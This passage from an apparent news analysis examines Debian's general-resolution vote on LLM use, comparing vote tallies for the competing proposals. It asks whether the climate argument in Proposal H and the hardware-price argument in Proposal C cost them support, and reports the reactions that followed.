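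H also beat the three proposals that would have restricted LLM use most: Proposal A by 232 votes to 92, Proposal C by 203 to 124 and Proposal G by 179 to 148. The most likely explanation is that H, despite its title, forbids nothing, so developers who use agents could vote for it and continue to use them. Voters seem to have been more willing to accept a strong statement about climate than a rule about how they work.

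H had 154 voters who ranked it above the winner, E, the most of any losing proposal. B had 148 and F had 130. But H also had more opponents than B or F, and it lost to E by 90 votes, while B lost by 55 and F by 80.

Levsen's proposal also attracted 17 seconders, more than any other. Proposal E had 11. Seconding a proposal helps put it on the ballot and doesn't necessarily mean supporting it. Levsen also seconded Proposal D, which accepts AI-assisted work. Still, the number of seconders shows that a sizeable group wanted Debian to vote on the climate argument.

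### Did the climate argument cost votes?

The best comparison for Proposal H is Tobias Frost's Proposal F, which shares much of H's practical wording and also bans nothing. F lists concerns about copyright, privacy, quality and the health of free-software communities. H includes these but puts climate first. F beat H by 225 votes to 155.

More voters also found F acceptable, with 276 ranking it above "none of the above" compared with 225 for H. At least 51 voters therefore accepted F but not H. They were willing to have Debian discourage AI, but not in the way H did. If climate was the reason, it lost H the support of at least 12% of voters.

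The climate argument may also have attracted some voters. At least 24 ranked H above the winner without ranking F above it. Something that H had and F lacked made them prefer H to a neutral statement, and climate is an obvious candidate. Taken together, the numbers suggest that putting climate first made the proposal more divisive, winning stronger support from some voters and losing others who would have accepted a milder text.

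This isn't a clean test, because the two texts differ in other ways that could have affected the result:

- **Tone.** Levsen wrote that the proposal's supporters "condemn" LLM usage and that "the planet is burning". Frost listed concerns without condemning anything.
- **Freedom to refuse.** F explicitly protects contributors and maintainers who choose not to use or accept AI-assisted work. H has no such clause.
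- **Confidentiality.** F warns contributors not to give private information to outside AI services, while H doesn't mention this.
- **Priorities.** A voter might be very worried about climate change but think that a Linux distribution should confine its statements to software.

A better test would have offered F in two versions that differed only by a paragraph about climate. Even then, a ranked ballot couldn't have shown whether voters rejected the longer version because they doubted the facts, thought the subject was outside Debian's purpose, or expected the statement to achieve nothing.

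Of the permissive proposals B and D, only B names environmental impact, yet it beat D by 181 votes to 136. The texts also differ in other ways, such as B's rule about bulk changes, but the result is consistent with voters objecting more to climate as the deciding reason than to any mention of it.

### Hardware prices on the ballot

Only Ian Jackson's Proposal C mentioned hardware prices, and only briefly. It listed "economic bubbles and distortion of the computer hardware market" among the harms of LLMs, along with environmental damage, fraud, the exploitation of authors and hazards to users' mental health. It failed, with 176 votes for it and 230 for "none of the above".

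Proposal C's failure is weak evidence of what Debian's developers think of hardware prices. The proposal would also have required people to write all messages to other humans without LLM assistance and to disclose any use of LLMs for Debian work. Violations would have been treated as breaches of the code of conduct, leading to "swift and proportionate disciplinary action". A developer could share Codeberg's complaint about expensive drives and still reject these rules.

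Debian's developers therefore never voted on the hardware argument by itself. C's rules would also have done little to ease the shortage, since a ban on LLM-written emails would have almost no effect on orders for memory chips. The proposal also asked everyone, even outside Debian, to stop using LLMs. That could affect chip orders if enough people agreed, but Debian cannot make them.

### After the vote

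The result changed little in how Debian checks its software. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that reviewers still have to judge a patch mainly by reading it, because contributors don't have to say whether an LLM wrote it. This also makes the environmental effect of the decision hard to measure, since Debian's records can't show how much contributors use AI.

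A developer could care about the environment and still accept the winning text. Lucas Nussbaum, for example, named environmental impact as a concern in Proposal B but also seconded Proposals E and F, which omit it. Proposal E allows Debian's position to evolve without another general resolution, so developers could add an acknowledgement of environmental impact by consensus. The vote suggests that they would agree more easily on a sentence like the one in Proposal B than on Levsen's argument.

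Antoine Le Gonidec, the developer who resigned over the result, had seconded Proposals A, C, G and H. It's FOSS's *Debian AI Vote has Divided the Community* quotes part of the resignation message, in which Le Gonidec refuses to be associated with Debian after this decision and calls a neutral stance in the face of fascism "active collaboration". In the quoted part, Le Gonidec objects to being complicit and doesn't mention climate. A statement that only discouraged LLMs might not have met this objection either, since other members could still have used them.

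According to It's FOSS, reactions outside the project were also divided. Some users accepted the decision, while others called Debian "Slopian" or talked about moving to BSD, another family of free operating systems. Abhishek Prakash, who wrote the article, expects the vote to set a precedent and encourage more projects to embrace AI. This is plausible because many distributions build on Debian and projects copy each other's policies. But most projects with a policy permitted AI before Debian voted, so it will be hard to tell which later decisions Debian influenced.
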